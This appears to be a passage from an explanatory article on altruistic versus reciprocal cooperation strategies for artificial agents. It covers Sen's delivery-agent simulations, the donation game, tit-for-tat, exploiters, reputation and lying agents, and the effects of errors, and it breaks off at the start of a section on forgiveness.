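# Altruistic and reciprocal strategies for cooperation in artificial agents

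## What altruistic and reciprocal agents are, and the games used to compare them

An artificial agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions, and many work alongside agents with different owners. Designers must decide when an agent should spend its own time or money on somebody else's task. An altruistic agent helps even though doing so leaves it worse off, whatever the other party has done or will do. A reciprocal agent decides whether to help based on how the other party has behaved. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have compared these two strategies for about half a century, mostly using small games whose payoffs fit in a four-cell table.

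### Two delivery agents

Suppose two delivery agents, X and Y, start from the same depot. X has a packet for an address three units down the road, and Y has one for an address two units down the same road. Delivering its own packet would take Y 4 units of effort, there and back. X passes Y's address anyway, so carrying Y's packet would take X only 2 extra units of effort, one for each unit of road on which it carries both packets. Y asks X to deliver the packet.

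Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, simulated groups of up to 100 such agents. An altruistic X ("philanthropic" in the paper's vocabulary) takes the packet, and takes the next one too. A reciprocal X first looks up its balance with Y: everything it has saved through Y's help, minus everything it has spent on helping Y. A formula then turns the balance into a chance of saying yes:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp[(C − βA − B) / τ])

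Here C is the extra cost of the favour, A is X's average cost per delivery and B is the balance. The constant β sets how much X will do for a stranger, and τ sets how sharply the chance of accepting changes with cost and balance. With the paper's values (β = 0.5, τ = 0.75) and an average delivery cost of 4, X accepts Y's first request with probability 0.5. If X accepts and Y never returns the favour, the balance falls to −2 and the chance that X accepts the same request again drops to about 6.5 percent. After a second unreturned favour, it drops to 0.5 percent. If Y had instead saved X 4 units earlier, X would accept more than 99 percent of the time.

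The agents accept some early requests at random so that helping can begin. If they helped only those who had already helped them, no agent would ever help first.

Sen found that when every agent was altruistic, they travelled about a third less than agents that each worked alone. Groups of only reciprocal agents did almost as well, because after enough exchanges they treated one another much as altruistic agents would. Comparing the two designs only among their own kind therefore reveals little. The differences appear when the partner is of another kind or when something goes wrong.

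### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Packets differ in cost and distance, which makes it hard to tell what causes a result. Most of the research therefore uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016) gives the usual notation. If both players cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the penalty. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the "sucker's payoff". The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

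The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with a simple story behind the numbers. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that the partner receives a larger benefit b. It follows that T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to an agent are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 (R) | −1 (S) |
| **Agent defects** | 3 (T) | 0 (P) |

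In both columns, the agent gets 1 more by defecting because it saves the cost of helping. But if both agents defect for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated. An agent's payoff depends more on its partner's choice, which changes it by 3, than on its own, which changes it by 1.

When two agents play only once, an agent that counts only its own payoff will defect. Repeated play can change this because the partner can respond in later rounds. Theorists usually model repeated play with a fixed continuation probability w, the chance after each round that the same two agents play another. At w = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average. Theorists prefer a random stop to a known number of rounds because two payoff-maximising agents who know which round is last will both defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then earns nothing in return, so they defect in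 that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A strategy for the repeated game specifies a move for every possible history. The altruistic strategy is to always cooperate. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose a partner cooperates, defects once, then cooperates twice more. An agent that always cooperates scores 2, −1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5, while the partner scores 9. A tit-for-tat agent defects in round three and scores 2, −1, 3 and 2, so both finish with 6. The partner would have scored 8 against either agent by cooperating throughout, so defecting once earned it 1 extra point against the altruistic agent but lost it 2 points against the reciprocal one. It loses those points only if there is a third round, which is why w matters so much to reciprocal strategies.

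### Rules of action and objectives

"Always cooperate" and "tit-for-tat" are rules that specify what an agent does but not why. A designer can instead build altruism or reciprocity into the agent's objective, the quantity it tries to maximize. A term in the objective that depends on other agents' payoffs is called a social preference.

Economists distinguish altruism from reciprocity in people. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls preferences altruistic if they increase with other people's material consumption. The survey describes two kinds of reciprocity. In *intrinsic* reciprocity, a person gives more weight to someone else's welfare after kind treatment and less after unkind treatment. In *instrumental* reciprocity, a selfish person returns favours because the relationship, or a reputation for reliability, is worth money.

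The same act can come from any of these sources. Suppose Y carried a packet for X yesterday, and today X carries one for Y, at a cost of 1 to itself and a benefit of 3 to Y. At least five different programs would have done the same. Their choices diverge once X learns that it will never meet Y again, and diverge further if the cost of the favour then rises to 2.

| What X runs on | Likely to meet again, cost 1 | Last meeting, cost 1 | Last meeting, cost 2 |
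|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: always cooperate | helps | helps | helps |
| Rule: tit-for-tat | helps | helps | helps |
| Objective: own payoff plus half of Y's | helps | helps | refuses |
| Objective: own payoff, plus half of Y's if Y helped last time, minus half if Y refused | helps | helps | refuses |
| Objective: own payoff only, expecting Y to return favours | helps | refuses | refuses |

Half of Y's benefit is 1.5, which is more than a cost of 1 but less than a cost of 2. The selfish program helped only to gain in later rounds, so it has no reason to help when there are none.

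If Y had refused to help yesterday, the strategies in the table would divide differently. At a last meeting where helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1, "always cooperate" and the fixed positive weight would still lead to help, but tit-for-tat and the shifting weight would not. The shifting weight can also lead an agent to harm Y, whereas tit-for-tat never does more than withhold help. An agent that counts Y's losses as half a gain will give up 1 to make Y lose 3.

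The terms "altruistic agent" and "reciprocal agent" describe how an agent behaves, whatever its objective. An agent with an altruistic objective therefore counts as altruistic only while it helps others, and it stops helping when that would lower its own payoff too much. Some sources classify strategies by motive instead. For example, an article in Boston Review counts tit-for-tat as "weak reciprocity", its name for self-interested cooperation, although a program can follow tit-for-tat without having any interests.

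It is difficult to infer motive from conduct. Sobel's running example is Paul, an executive who loses his job after more than ten years and sabotages the company's files. If Paul is protecting future income, for example by showing later employers that he will retaliate if mistreated, he should be less inclined to sabotage the older he is, and he needs people to know that he did it. If he is repaying an injury, his age should not matter much, but it should matter whether his boss had any choice. Such predictions can refute a particular model but rarely a whole approach, because its defenders can nearly always build another version that fits the observation. The motive still matters in practice, because an employer should change Paul's incentives after he leaves if he is calculating, but treat him better beforehand if he would act out of grievance.

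### Direct and indirect reciprocity

In all these examples X responds to what Y did to X. This is direct reciprocity, and it needs only X's own memory and some way of recognising Y. Indirect reciprocity depends on reputation. X helps Y because Y has helped others, and X may later receive help from an agent it has never met. In a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that Phelps describes, every agent has a public "image score", which goes up by one when it cooperates and down by one when it defects. Agents called discriminators help only partners with a positive score. Under some restrictive assumptions, a large enough initial share of discriminators eventually drives defectors out of the population. Private memory becomes less useful as a group grows, because the same pair seldom meets twice. Public scores have to be accurate and reach everyone. Phelps found that both forms of reciprocity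 persist together in groups of intermediate size.

### Trivers and Axelrod

The idea of conditional help as a stable arrangement came from biology. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers modelled how natural selection could favour costly help between unrelated individuals while working against cheaters, who take help and do not return it. He applied the model to cleaning symbioses (in which one animal picks parasites off another), warning cries in birds, and humans. His term has caused some confusion because "reciprocal altruism" is conditional, so an animal that practises it is a reciprocal agent, not an altruistic one. Sen prefers "reciprocal behavior" for this reason.

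Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ran the programs against one another and added up their points. Tit-for-tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had entered, came first. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, and tit-for-tat won again. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a match, but it had the highest total because so many of its partners ended up cooperating with it.

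*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports the first systematic attempt to rerun the second contest. Only a report survives from the first tournament. The entrants' Fortran programs survive from the second, but the final tournament code does not, so the researchers got the old programs to compile again and called them, unaltered, from modern software. Tit-for-tat won again, and successful entries tended to be cooperative, responsive to defection and willing to forgive. But a good part of tit-for-tat's success was due to the original field, which especially favoured it. It is hard to beat as long as the 1980s entries make up most of the competition.

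Every round of Axelrod's contest was identical, but favours outside a tournament seldom are. Sen imagines that A collects B's photographs from a shop, which takes five minutes, and then asks B for a lift to the airport, which takes two hours. Tit-for-tat has no way to compare the two. In the delivery simulation, groups made up only of tit-for-tat agents had slightly lower average costs (by under 5 percent) than groups of agents that kept balances, but their work was spread much less evenly, which an average payoff can hide. The balance-keeping agents also assume that the helper and the agent being helped agree on what a favour cost.

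### Four tests

Four problems separate altruistic from reciprocal agents, and all four can arise at the depot. The first is exploitation, where Y asks for help every day but never carries anything, and an altruistic X keeps helping anyway. The second is error, where a lost message makes Y's help look like a refusal, so a tit-for-tat X withholds help in return. The third is punishment, where X can go beyond refusing help and accept a loss to make Y worse off. The fourth is scarcity, where X may have only enough fuel for its own deliveries, so helping Y puts X's work or survival at risk.

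## How each strategy fares against exploiters

The simplest exploiter accepts help and defects in every round. With b = 3 and c = 1, an altruistic agent that meets one pays 1 in each round and gets nothing back, while the exploiter collects 3. A tit-for-tat agent also pays 1 in the first round, because it opens by cooperating. From the second round on it defects for as long as the exploiter does, and neither gains or loses anything more. Each cell below gives what the agent on the left earns over ten rounds:

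| | Against an altruistic agent | Against tit-for-tat | Against an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| **Always defect** | 30 | 3 | 0 |

The altruistic agent's loss grows with every round, whereas the tit-for-tat agent's loss stops at 1. Even so, the exploiter finishes ahead of both partners. Tit-for-tat can outscore the exploiter overall only by earning more in matches against other agents.

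### How likely another round has to be

Suppose that everyone in a population plays tit-for-tat and one agent switches to constant defection. With continuation probability w, a pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate in all of them, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − w). The defector earns b in the first round and 0 afterwards. Defecting therefore pays less than tit-for-tat if

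(b − c) / (1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − bw, which simplifies to

w > c / b

Helping a tit-for-tat partner costs c now and gives a chance w of receiving b in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if wb is larger than c. In the running example, w must be above 1/3, so pairs need to play only slightly more than one and a half rounds on average. At w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat agent earns 20 from each partner of its own kind, while a defector earns 3 from each tit-for-tat partner. At w = 0.2, the tit-for-tat agent earns 2.5 and the defector still earns 3, so defecting is better. Axelrod (2000) calls the prospect of later rounds the "shadow of the future".

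An exploiter could instead alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. Tit-for-tat copies each move one round later, so this exploiter alternately earns 3 and −1. Its total is (b − wc)/(1 − w²), or about 11 at w = 0.9. This is less than the tit-for-tat agent's total under the same condition, w > c/b.

The condition applies to defending a population that already plays tit-for-tat. It is harder for tit-for-tat to become established among defectors, because a lone tit-for-tat agent loses 1 to every partner while the defectors lose nothing to one another. If agents meet at random and a share y play tit-for-tat while the rest defect, then at w = 0.9 the tit-for-tat agents average 20y − (1 − y) and the defectors average 3y. Tit-for-tat earns more once y passes 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. If a share y are instead altruistic and the rest defect, the altruistic agents average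 30y − 10 and the defectors average 30y, so the altruistic agents earn 10 less whatever their share.

### How altruistic agents let exploiters in

If a tit-for-tat population contains some altruistic agents but no exploiters, and nobody makes mistakes, every pair cooperates in every round and every agent earns 20 over ten rounds. Because the two strategies earn the same, neither has an advantage when agents copy the highest earners or when high earners leave more copies of themselves. The share of altruistic agents therefore drifts up and down by chance.

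The drift matters once an exploiter arrives. Let x be the share of altruistic agents and 1 − x the share playing tit-for-tat. The exploiter earns 30 from each altruistic partner and 3 from each tit-for-tat partner, so its average is

30x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 27x

The residents average 20. The exploiter earns more than that when 27x > 17, or when x is above about 63 percent. Below that share, it earns less and dies out.

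Longer relationships barely help the residents. Over 100 rounds they earn 200 and the exploiter earns 3 + 297x, which moves the threshold only to 66 percent. The threshold can never rise above two thirds (in general, 1 − c/b). An exploiter earns 3 a round from altruistic partners and almost nothing from the rest, so it beats the residents' 2 a round whenever more than two thirds of its partners are altruistic. A high w therefore protects tit-for-tat from exploiters, but not a population in which tit-for-tat has become rare.

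Exploiters may lose their gains because the altruistic agents they harm most are also their main source of payoff. Suppose the population has shifted to 20 percent altruistic agents, 30 percent tit-for-tat and 50 percent exploiters. The average payoff is now 5 for altruistic agents, 6.9 for exploiters and 9.5 for tit-for-tat agents. Tit-for-tat grows again, and the drift can resume after the exploiters have gone. But if fewer than 1 in 18 of the remaining agents play tit-for-tat when the altruistic agents disappear, the exploiters take over permanently.

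These results assume that agents make no mistakes. With mistakes, the two cooperative strategies no longer tie, because one misread move can set a pair of tit-for-tat agents retaliating against each other.

### Unequal favours

In the donation game, both agents choose at once and every favour is the same size. Sen thought these assumptions made tit-for-tat a poor guide to most real exchanges. At the depot, one agent does extra work and the other benefits, and their roles may not reverse for a long time. Suppose Y helped X once and then asks for ten favours before X next needs anything. Under the most literal version of tit-for-tat, X grants all ten, because Y helped when X last asked. A designer could allow one favour for each favour received, but an exploiter could still do a small favour and ask for a large one in return.

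Sen also objected to tit-for-tat's first move. Agents that open by cooperating cooperate indefinitely, while agents that open by refusing never start. He considered both openings equally reasonable, so the outcome depends on an assumption that the strategy does not justify.

His own rule, which makes the chance of helping depend on the balance of past favours, avoids both problems. In the earlier example, one unreturned favour cut the chance of a second to 6.5 percent. Refusals don't change that chance, so a persistent exploiter should need about 15 more requests to get its second favour. The chance then falls again, so the third favour should take about 208 more.

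The balance also changes only when somebody does a favour, not when somebody refuses one, so an exploiter that has turned down every request X ever made still has a balance of 0 and a 50 percent chance of getting X's help. A tit-for-tat agent would have stopped helping after the first refusal. Sen suggested lowering the balance each time the other agent refuses, but he did not test it.

### Exploiters at the depot

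Besides altruistic and reciprocal agents, Sen simulated "selfish" and "individual" agents. Selfish agents are exploiters that ask for help but never give it. Individual agents neither ask for help nor give it, so they provide a baseline for the effort each delivery takes without cooperation.

Four roads led out from the depot, with addresses one, two or three units along each. An agent collecting a packet could ask for help from any other agent at the depot that was about to take the same road. It could ask only if the favour would save it more work than it created for the helper, so every accepted request left the group better off. Most runs had 100 agents with 100 to 500 deliveries each, and Sen averaged the results over ten randomly generated sets of deliveries.

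In uniform groups, the small gap between reciprocal and altruistic agents narrowed as the group grew from 25 agents to 100. Some of it remained because a reciprocal agent sometimes refused to help a partner that already owed it too much, even when helping would have saved the group some effort.

Sen then gave 100 agents, up to half of them exploiters, 500 deliveries each. The exploiters travelled less than agents working alone, but further than the reciprocal agents. Each reciprocal agent learned to refuse the exploiters, but it had to learn this separately and lost out while doing so. The reciprocal agents did noticeably worse than a group of altruistic agents with no exploiters.

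Whether exploiters or reciprocal agents did better depended on the number of deliveries. In groups with 25 exploiters and 75 reciprocal agents, the exploiters did better when everyone had only a few packets to deliver, because they had enough new victims to cover most of their deliveries and the reciprocal agents had too little time to make up for the effort they had lost. With more deliveries, the reciprocal agents clearly did better. An exploiter can take only a limited amount from each reciprocal agent before that agent stops helping, so its total gain depends on how many such agents there are. Two reciprocal agents can keep saving each other effort for as long as they have packets to deliver. Like w in the donation game, the number of deliveries determines whether the later gains from cooperation exceed the early gains from exploitation.

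Tit-for-tat also beat the exploiters in these groups. Its main weakness was that work was spread unevenly among the agents using it, but the spread became more even as the share of exploiters rose. Each tit-for-tat agent then helped fewer others, so there were fewer favours to distribute unequally. Among the balance-keeping agents, the work became less evenly spread because some happened to meet more exploiters than others.

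### How much to risk on a stranger

Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, left altruistic agents out of his next set of experiments because exploiters took advantage of them so easily in mixed groups. He looked instead at how generous a reciprocal agent should be at the start. The constant β controls this. The table gives the chance of accepting another favour of cost 2, again with an average delivery cost of 4, after a number of favours that the partner has not returned:

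| Unreturned favours so far | Cautious agent (β = 0.5) | Generous agent (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 93.5% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 6.5% |

A generous agent is exactly as wary after four unreturned favours as a cautious agent is after one. In groups of 100 agents with 500 deliveries each, cautious reciprocal agents did better than exploiters until about 80 percent of the group were exploiters. At about 90 percent, the cautious agents did more work than if they had ignored everyone else. Generous reciprocal agents did worse than exploiters in every mixture Sen tried.

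Caution was a disadvantage when exploiters were rare. With only 10 percent exploiters, reciprocal agents travelled less at the more generous setting, β = 2, than at β = 0.5, because they found good partners more reliably and had few exploiters to help. The exploiters gained even more from this generosity. A designer who only wants to reduce the total work might therefore choose β = 2, even though it would leave exploiters better off than the agents they exploit. Agents that can change strategy would then have a reason to become exploiters.

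### Gossip, lies and learned trust

Reciprocal agents could avoid much of the loss by warning one another. Sen built "believing" agents that ask everyone else about the agent requesting help. They replace B, the private balance in the formula for helping, with the sum of all the reported balances, including their own, so an exploiter's debts to the whole group count against it. With β = 2, the setting at which exploiters had previously won everywhere, sharing balances removed most of their advantage, and adding more exploiters barely changed how much they could take.

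But the agents could not tell in advance whose reports to believe. Sen programmed some exploiters to reverse the sign of any positive balance when reporting it. If Y has helped such an exploiter and left it with a balance of +4, the exploiter reports −4, so the most helpful agents receive the worst reports. The lies had no noticeable effect when there were few liars. Once liars made up about half the group, the false reports outweighed the true ones and the reciprocal agents stopped helping even one another.

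Colluding liars did far more damage. They defamed helpful agents in the same way, but also reported a balance of +10 for anybody who had not helped them, including all the other exploiters. A few dozen favourable reports can easily outweigh one agent's record of unreturned favours, so the believing agents ignored their own experience. Once the liars made up more than 20 percent of the group, they overwhelmed the believing agents. At worst, reciprocal agents did about 75 percent more work than they would have done alone. The liars cut their own work roughly in half when they made up about 60 percent of the group. Beyond 70 percent, their results also got worse because too few victims were left.

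Sen fixed this by having each agent count reports only from agents with which it has a positive balance, meaning they have saved it more than it has spent on them. Suppose X has never dealt with Y, and Y asks for a favour of cost 2. Z, which has often helped X, reports a balance of −2 with Y. L, which has never helped X, reports +10. If X believes both reports, it adds them up to +8 and almost certainly accepts. If X counts only Z's report, it uses −2 and accepts with probability 6.5 percent (at β = 0.5). X ignores L's reports whether they praise exploiters or slander helpful agents.

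In groups split evenly between reciprocal agents with learned trust and colluding liars, at β = 2, the reciprocal agents finished their 500 deliveries in about 1,630 units of time and the liars in about 1,944. Working alone takes about 2,000, so the liars saved less than 3 percent by lying and exploiting others. Reciprocal agents with learned trust pulled ahead after about 100 deliveries each, compared with about 500 for those that relied only on their own experience.

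Even with this repair, exploiters can take advantage of agents that are still finding out who is helpful. When Sen increased the group to 500 agents without giving anyone more deliveries, the liars came out ahead again, because each reciprocal agent lost a little to each of many liars. The liars also came out ahead when β was above 15, where reciprocal agents accept very large losses before giving up on a partner.

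Learned trust also relies on helpful agents telling the truth. Sen points out that a helpful agent might slander a good partner to keep that partner's time for itself. A patient exploiter could do something similar, since one small favour is enough to give it a positive balance and get its reports counted. Agents in these simulations never change strategy, and an exploiter cannot start again under a new name. In an open system where agents can easily create new identities, an exploiter could return with a balance of zero as often as it liked.

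### Reciprocal agents that exploit other cooperators

Constant defection is a crude way to exploit a mixed population, because it forgoes the gains from cooperating with tit-for-tat. A better method is to test whether each partner retaliates. The agent defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If the partner defects in the second round, the agent cooperates from then on. Otherwise, it defects for the rest of the match.

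Over ten rounds this tester earns 29 from an altruistic agent and 18 from a tit-for-tat agent. Its average is 18 + 11x, where x is the share of altruistic agents, so it beats the residents' 20 once x passes 18 percent, compared with 63 percent for a constant defector. The tester is a reciprocal agent because its help depends on how its partner behaves, but it treats altruistic partners almost as badly as a defector does. Its success cannot last if it becomes common, because when two testers meet, each mistakes the other's second move for a sign that it won't retaliate, and both then defect until the end and earn only 2.

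The economists Sethi and Somanathan had shown that a wide variety of reciprocal preferences can survive evolutionary pressure, but they suspected that fewer would survive once reciprocal agents competed with one another. In *Competition among cooperators* (2002), Danielson ran evolutionary simulations in which agents with different reciprocal preferences competed in a variety of games. Reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best level of cooperation. Some populations raced towards what he calls the "moral high ground", others went through unstable cycles of changing preferences, and others formed a hierarchy in which some cooperators exploited the rest.

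Exploitation can still occur in a population of agents that all reward kindness and resent unkindness. The agents may differ in how much mistreatment they tolerate, and the less tolerant ones can profit from the difference. A designer who admits only reciprocal agents may therefore fail to keep exploiters out.

### Leaving the exploiter

The agents discussed so far had to stay with their partners until the match ended, as in Axelrod's tournaments. *My Way or the Highway* describes a version of the tournament in which programs can leave. The strategy it proposes, MOTH, cooperates unconditionally but is ready to leave bad partners, so it is altruistic towards its current partner but reciprocal in choosing whom to keep. MOTH can out-compete tit-for-tat under a wide range of conditions.

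Leaving an exploiter can earn more than playing tit-for-tat because the agent can use the remaining rounds to look for a better partner. Both agents lose 1 point when they meet an exploiter, but the tit-for-tat agent then earns 0 until the match ends. Suppose half of the available partners are exploiters, the other half cooperate, and finding a new partner takes no rounds and loses no points. Over ten rounds, the agent that leaves averages about 17 points and the tit-for-tat agent 9.5.

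The exploiter can also move on. In the same setting, it averages 15 by finding a new partner each round. If only 10 percent of available partners are exploiters, it averages 27, well above the 19.7 of an agent that leaves. Leaving therefore protects the agent that leaves but may do nothing to stop the exploiter, which finds another partner. The exploiter's income falls as cooperators settle down with one another, because the partners still available are then mostly exploiters.

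*Resisting Exploitation Through Rewiring in Social Networks* (Crawford, Nanda Kumar and Sen, 2018) simulated 100 agents that played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Agents could cut ties with unsatisfactory neighbours and connect to friends of friends. "Sympathetic" agents gave equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, while "selfish" agents counted only their own. Selfish agents did better than sympathetic ones when the two types met. But in a network that also included reciprocal agents and agents that disliked unequal payoffs, the sympathetic agents earned the most and the selfish agents the least. The selfish agents could not cooperate with the reciprocal or equality-minded agents, and they ended up isolated.

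Sen, Crawford and colleagues (2020) examined the model in more detail in *Effects of parity, sympathy and reciprocity in increasing social welfare* and found a different order. The sympathetic agents always cooperated at the payoffs used, so they were altruistic in practice. They again came first when the reciprocal agents were "strict", but this time the selfish agents came second and the strict reciprocal agents last. More lenient reciprocal agents, called "considerate", did better than all the others, including the altruistic agents.

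The strict agents failed because they defected on the first move. A reciprocal agent in this model adds half of its partner's payoff to half of its own if the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, the strict agent subtracts half of the partner's payoff, while the considerate agent subtracts only a quarter. With a stranger, both assume that cooperation and defection are equally likely. The strict agent then values defecting at 1.25 and cooperating at 1.2, so it defects, and two strict agents that start this way never stop defecting against each other. The smaller subtraction raises the value of cooperating to about 1.84 for the considerate agent, so it cooperates first. The first move, which Sen had identified as a weakness of tit-for-tat in 1996, therefore determined whether reciprocal agents finished first or last.

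How readily agents left also mattered. After 100 rounds, each agent could drop its least valued neighbour in any round if the expected value of playing with that neighbour was no higher than a set threshold, which the researchers call the connection cost. They also derived formulas to predict the outcome in other populations. The following are their predicted total payoffs over 250 rounds for a population of 1,000, of which 900 are exploiters:

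| Agent type | Threshold −1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 51 | 801 | 20 |
| Altruistic | 203 | 611 | 1,821 |
| Strict reciprocal | 100 | 995 | 1,197 |
| Considerate reciprocal | 198 | 1,589 | 1,630 |

When the threshold for leaving a neighbour is −1, no agent leaves. At 0.5, exploiters leave one another and concentrate on the altruistic agents, which keep them as neighbours because of how they value each round. An altruistic agent averages the two payoffs. The exploiter gains 5.1 and the altruistic agent loses 0.1, so the altruistic agent values the round at 2.5 and stays unless the threshold is at least 2.5. At a threshold of 3 it leaves, and it goes from earning less than the exploiters to earning about ninety times as much. An agent that values others' payoffs needs a separate reason to leave an exploiter, because its objective counts the exploiter's gains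 as a success.

These payoffs also make altruism unusually safe. They match a donation game in which the helper loses 0.1 and the receiver gains 5.1, a ratio of 51 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the running example. One round with a cooperator makes up for 50 exploited rounds. Sen and colleagues repeated the main simulations with a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 5.5 and got the same ranking, but 11 to 1 is still high. At 3 to 1, two exploited rounds cancel out one good one, so an altruistic agent would have much less time to find cooperators.

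### When reciprocity evolves

If most agents had nothing to gain from exploiting others, reciprocity might not be worthwhile. *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies* (Romano, Saral and De Dreu, 2025) tested this by giving two kinds of agent different payoffs. It named one kind after Rousseau, who imagined a peaceful state of nature, and the other after Hobbes, who imagined a state of war.

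| Payoff to | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseauian agent | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hobbesian agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A Rousseauian agent does best when both agents cooperate, and it defects only to protect itself. A Hobbesian agent does best by defecting against a cooperator, but it would rather cooperate with a defector than have both defect. Agents of either kind could follow one of five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, copy the partner's last move ("match"), or do the opposite ("mismatch"). Matching was tit-for-tat with a random first move.

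Romano and colleagues put 240 agents in each population and varied the share of Hobbesian agents from none to all. Agents that earned more left more copies in the next generation, but the share of each kind stayed fixed. The continuation probability ranged from 0.6 to 0.99, and agents occasionally made mistakes. The researchers ran every combination of settings 1,000 times, with each run lasting 1,000 generations.

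In populations of only Rousseauian agents, unconditional cooperation was the most successful strategy at every continuation probability, and matching did poorly. Unconditional cooperation also survived among Rousseauian agents when a quarter of the population was Hobbesian. When half or more was Hobbesian, matching replaced it, especially when pairs were likely to meet again. Hobbesian agents did best by mismatching, whatever their share of the population. They exploited partners that cooperated and gave way to partners that defected, so Rousseauian agents had to be able to defect back.

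The random first move explains part of matching's failure in peaceful populations. Two agents that always cooperate earn 2 each per round. Two matching agents cooperate throughout a quarter of the time, defect throughout a quarter of the time, and take turns exploiting each other the other half, so they average only 1 each per round. When Romano and colleagues replaced matching with tit-for-tat, which always opens by cooperating, reciprocity did better in the all-Rousseauian population and still did well where Hobbesian agents were common.

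The researchers also ran their five strategies in a standard prisoner's dilemma. Matching evolved there too, but less readily than it did among Rousseauian agents facing many Hobbesian ones. One likely reason is that the share of Hobbesian agents was fixed. In the donation game, tit-for-tat can drive out exploiters, but altruistic agents can then replace it by chance because they do just as well once the exploiters are gone. When exploiters are always present, altruistic agents remain at a disadvantage, which prevents this drift.

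An altruistic agent is a reasonable choice where partners gain little by exploiting it, and a reciprocal agent is reasonable where many partners would profit from exploiting an altruist. The simulations do not show which kind of reciprocity is best, because Romano and colleagues left out strategies that sometimes forgive a defection and those that never forgive one.

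## Errors, retaliation and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move, whether or not the partner meant to make it. Suppose X and Y both play tit-for-tat with b = 3 and c = 1. X intends to cooperate in every round, but something goes wrong in round 3 and it defects:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X's move** | cooperate | cooperate | defect (mistake) | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
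| **Y's move** | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| **X's payoff** | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| **Y's payoff** | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

In round 4, Y retaliates for X's mistake while X copies Y's earlier cooperation. In round 5, X retaliates for Y's retaliation. The two agents keep taking turns defecting, and each averages a payoff of 1 per round instead of 2.

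In each round of this cycle, one agent is due to cooperate and the other to defect, so a second mistake by either agent leaves both making the same move, which they then repeat. They go on cooperating if the agent due to defect made the mistake, and go on defecting if the agent due to cooperate made it. *Include noise*, a page in the documentation of the Axelrod software library for running tournaments, shows a match that ends in mutual defection. One flipped move in round 4 starts the alternation, and another in round 8 ends it.

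### What rare errors cost

Suppose that every move has a small chance ε of going wrong and that the match is very long. Two tit-for-tat agents are always in one of three phases: both cooperate and earn 2 each, they take turns defecting and average 1 each, or both defect and earn 0. Either agent's mistake ends mutual cooperation, so the chance of leaving that phase is 2ε per round. The chance of returning to it from the alternating phase is only ε, because only one of the two possible mistakes has that effect. In the long run, departures and returns must balance, so the pair spends twice as much time alternating as cooperating. The same argument applies to mutual defection. The pair therefore cooperates for a quarter of the time, alternates for half of it and defects for a quarter, and each agent averages

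¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1

The result does not depend on the error rate, because rarer errors make every phase last longer without changing the share of time spent in each. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the general formula, (R + S + T + P)/4, which equals (b − c)/2 in the donation game.

Mistakes do much less damage in short matches. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, a pair takes 50 rounds on average to make its first mistake, and the chance of any mistake in a ten-round match is about 18 percent.

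Two altruistic agents lose almost nothing to mistakes, however long the game lasts, because a mistake prevents help in only one round and doesn't affect later rounds. At an error rate of 1 percent, each agent averages 1.98 per round.

Errors therefore break the tie between altruistic agents and tit-for-tat. In a long match, an altruistic agent earns nearly 2 from a tit-for-tat partner, while two tit-for-tat agents earn only 1 from each other, so altruistic agents no longer need luck to spread through a tit-for-tat population. *The Calculus of Selfishness* (Sigmund, 2010) compares the result to rock-paper-scissors, because altruists displace tit-for-tat, exploiters displace altruists, and tit-for-tat displaces exploiters.

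An agent that tries to help may fail because it has no fuel, but agents rarely help by accident. If only attempts to help can fail, two tit-for-tat agents cannot leave mutual defection once they reach it, and their long-run average falls from 1 to 0. In this version of Sigmund's model, cooperation eventually disappears from a population of altruists, exploiters and tit-for-tat agents.

### Errors of action and errors of perception

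X's mistake in round 3 was an error of action, because X did something it had not intended and both agents could see what it did. In an error of perception, X carries the packet as promised but Y records a refusal. X does not know this, so Y's next refusal looks to X like an unprovoked defection. Tit-for-tat responds to both kinds of error with the same cycle of retaliation. Some other strategies can correct an error of action but not an error of perception, because they need the two agents to agree on who was at fault.

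Sen's balance-keeping agents avoid part of the problem. Refusals, real or imagined, don't affect their balances and so give them nothing to retaliate for. An unrecorded favour can still do harm, because the helper's balance then shows a larger debt than the other agent's does.

### Forgiving some defections

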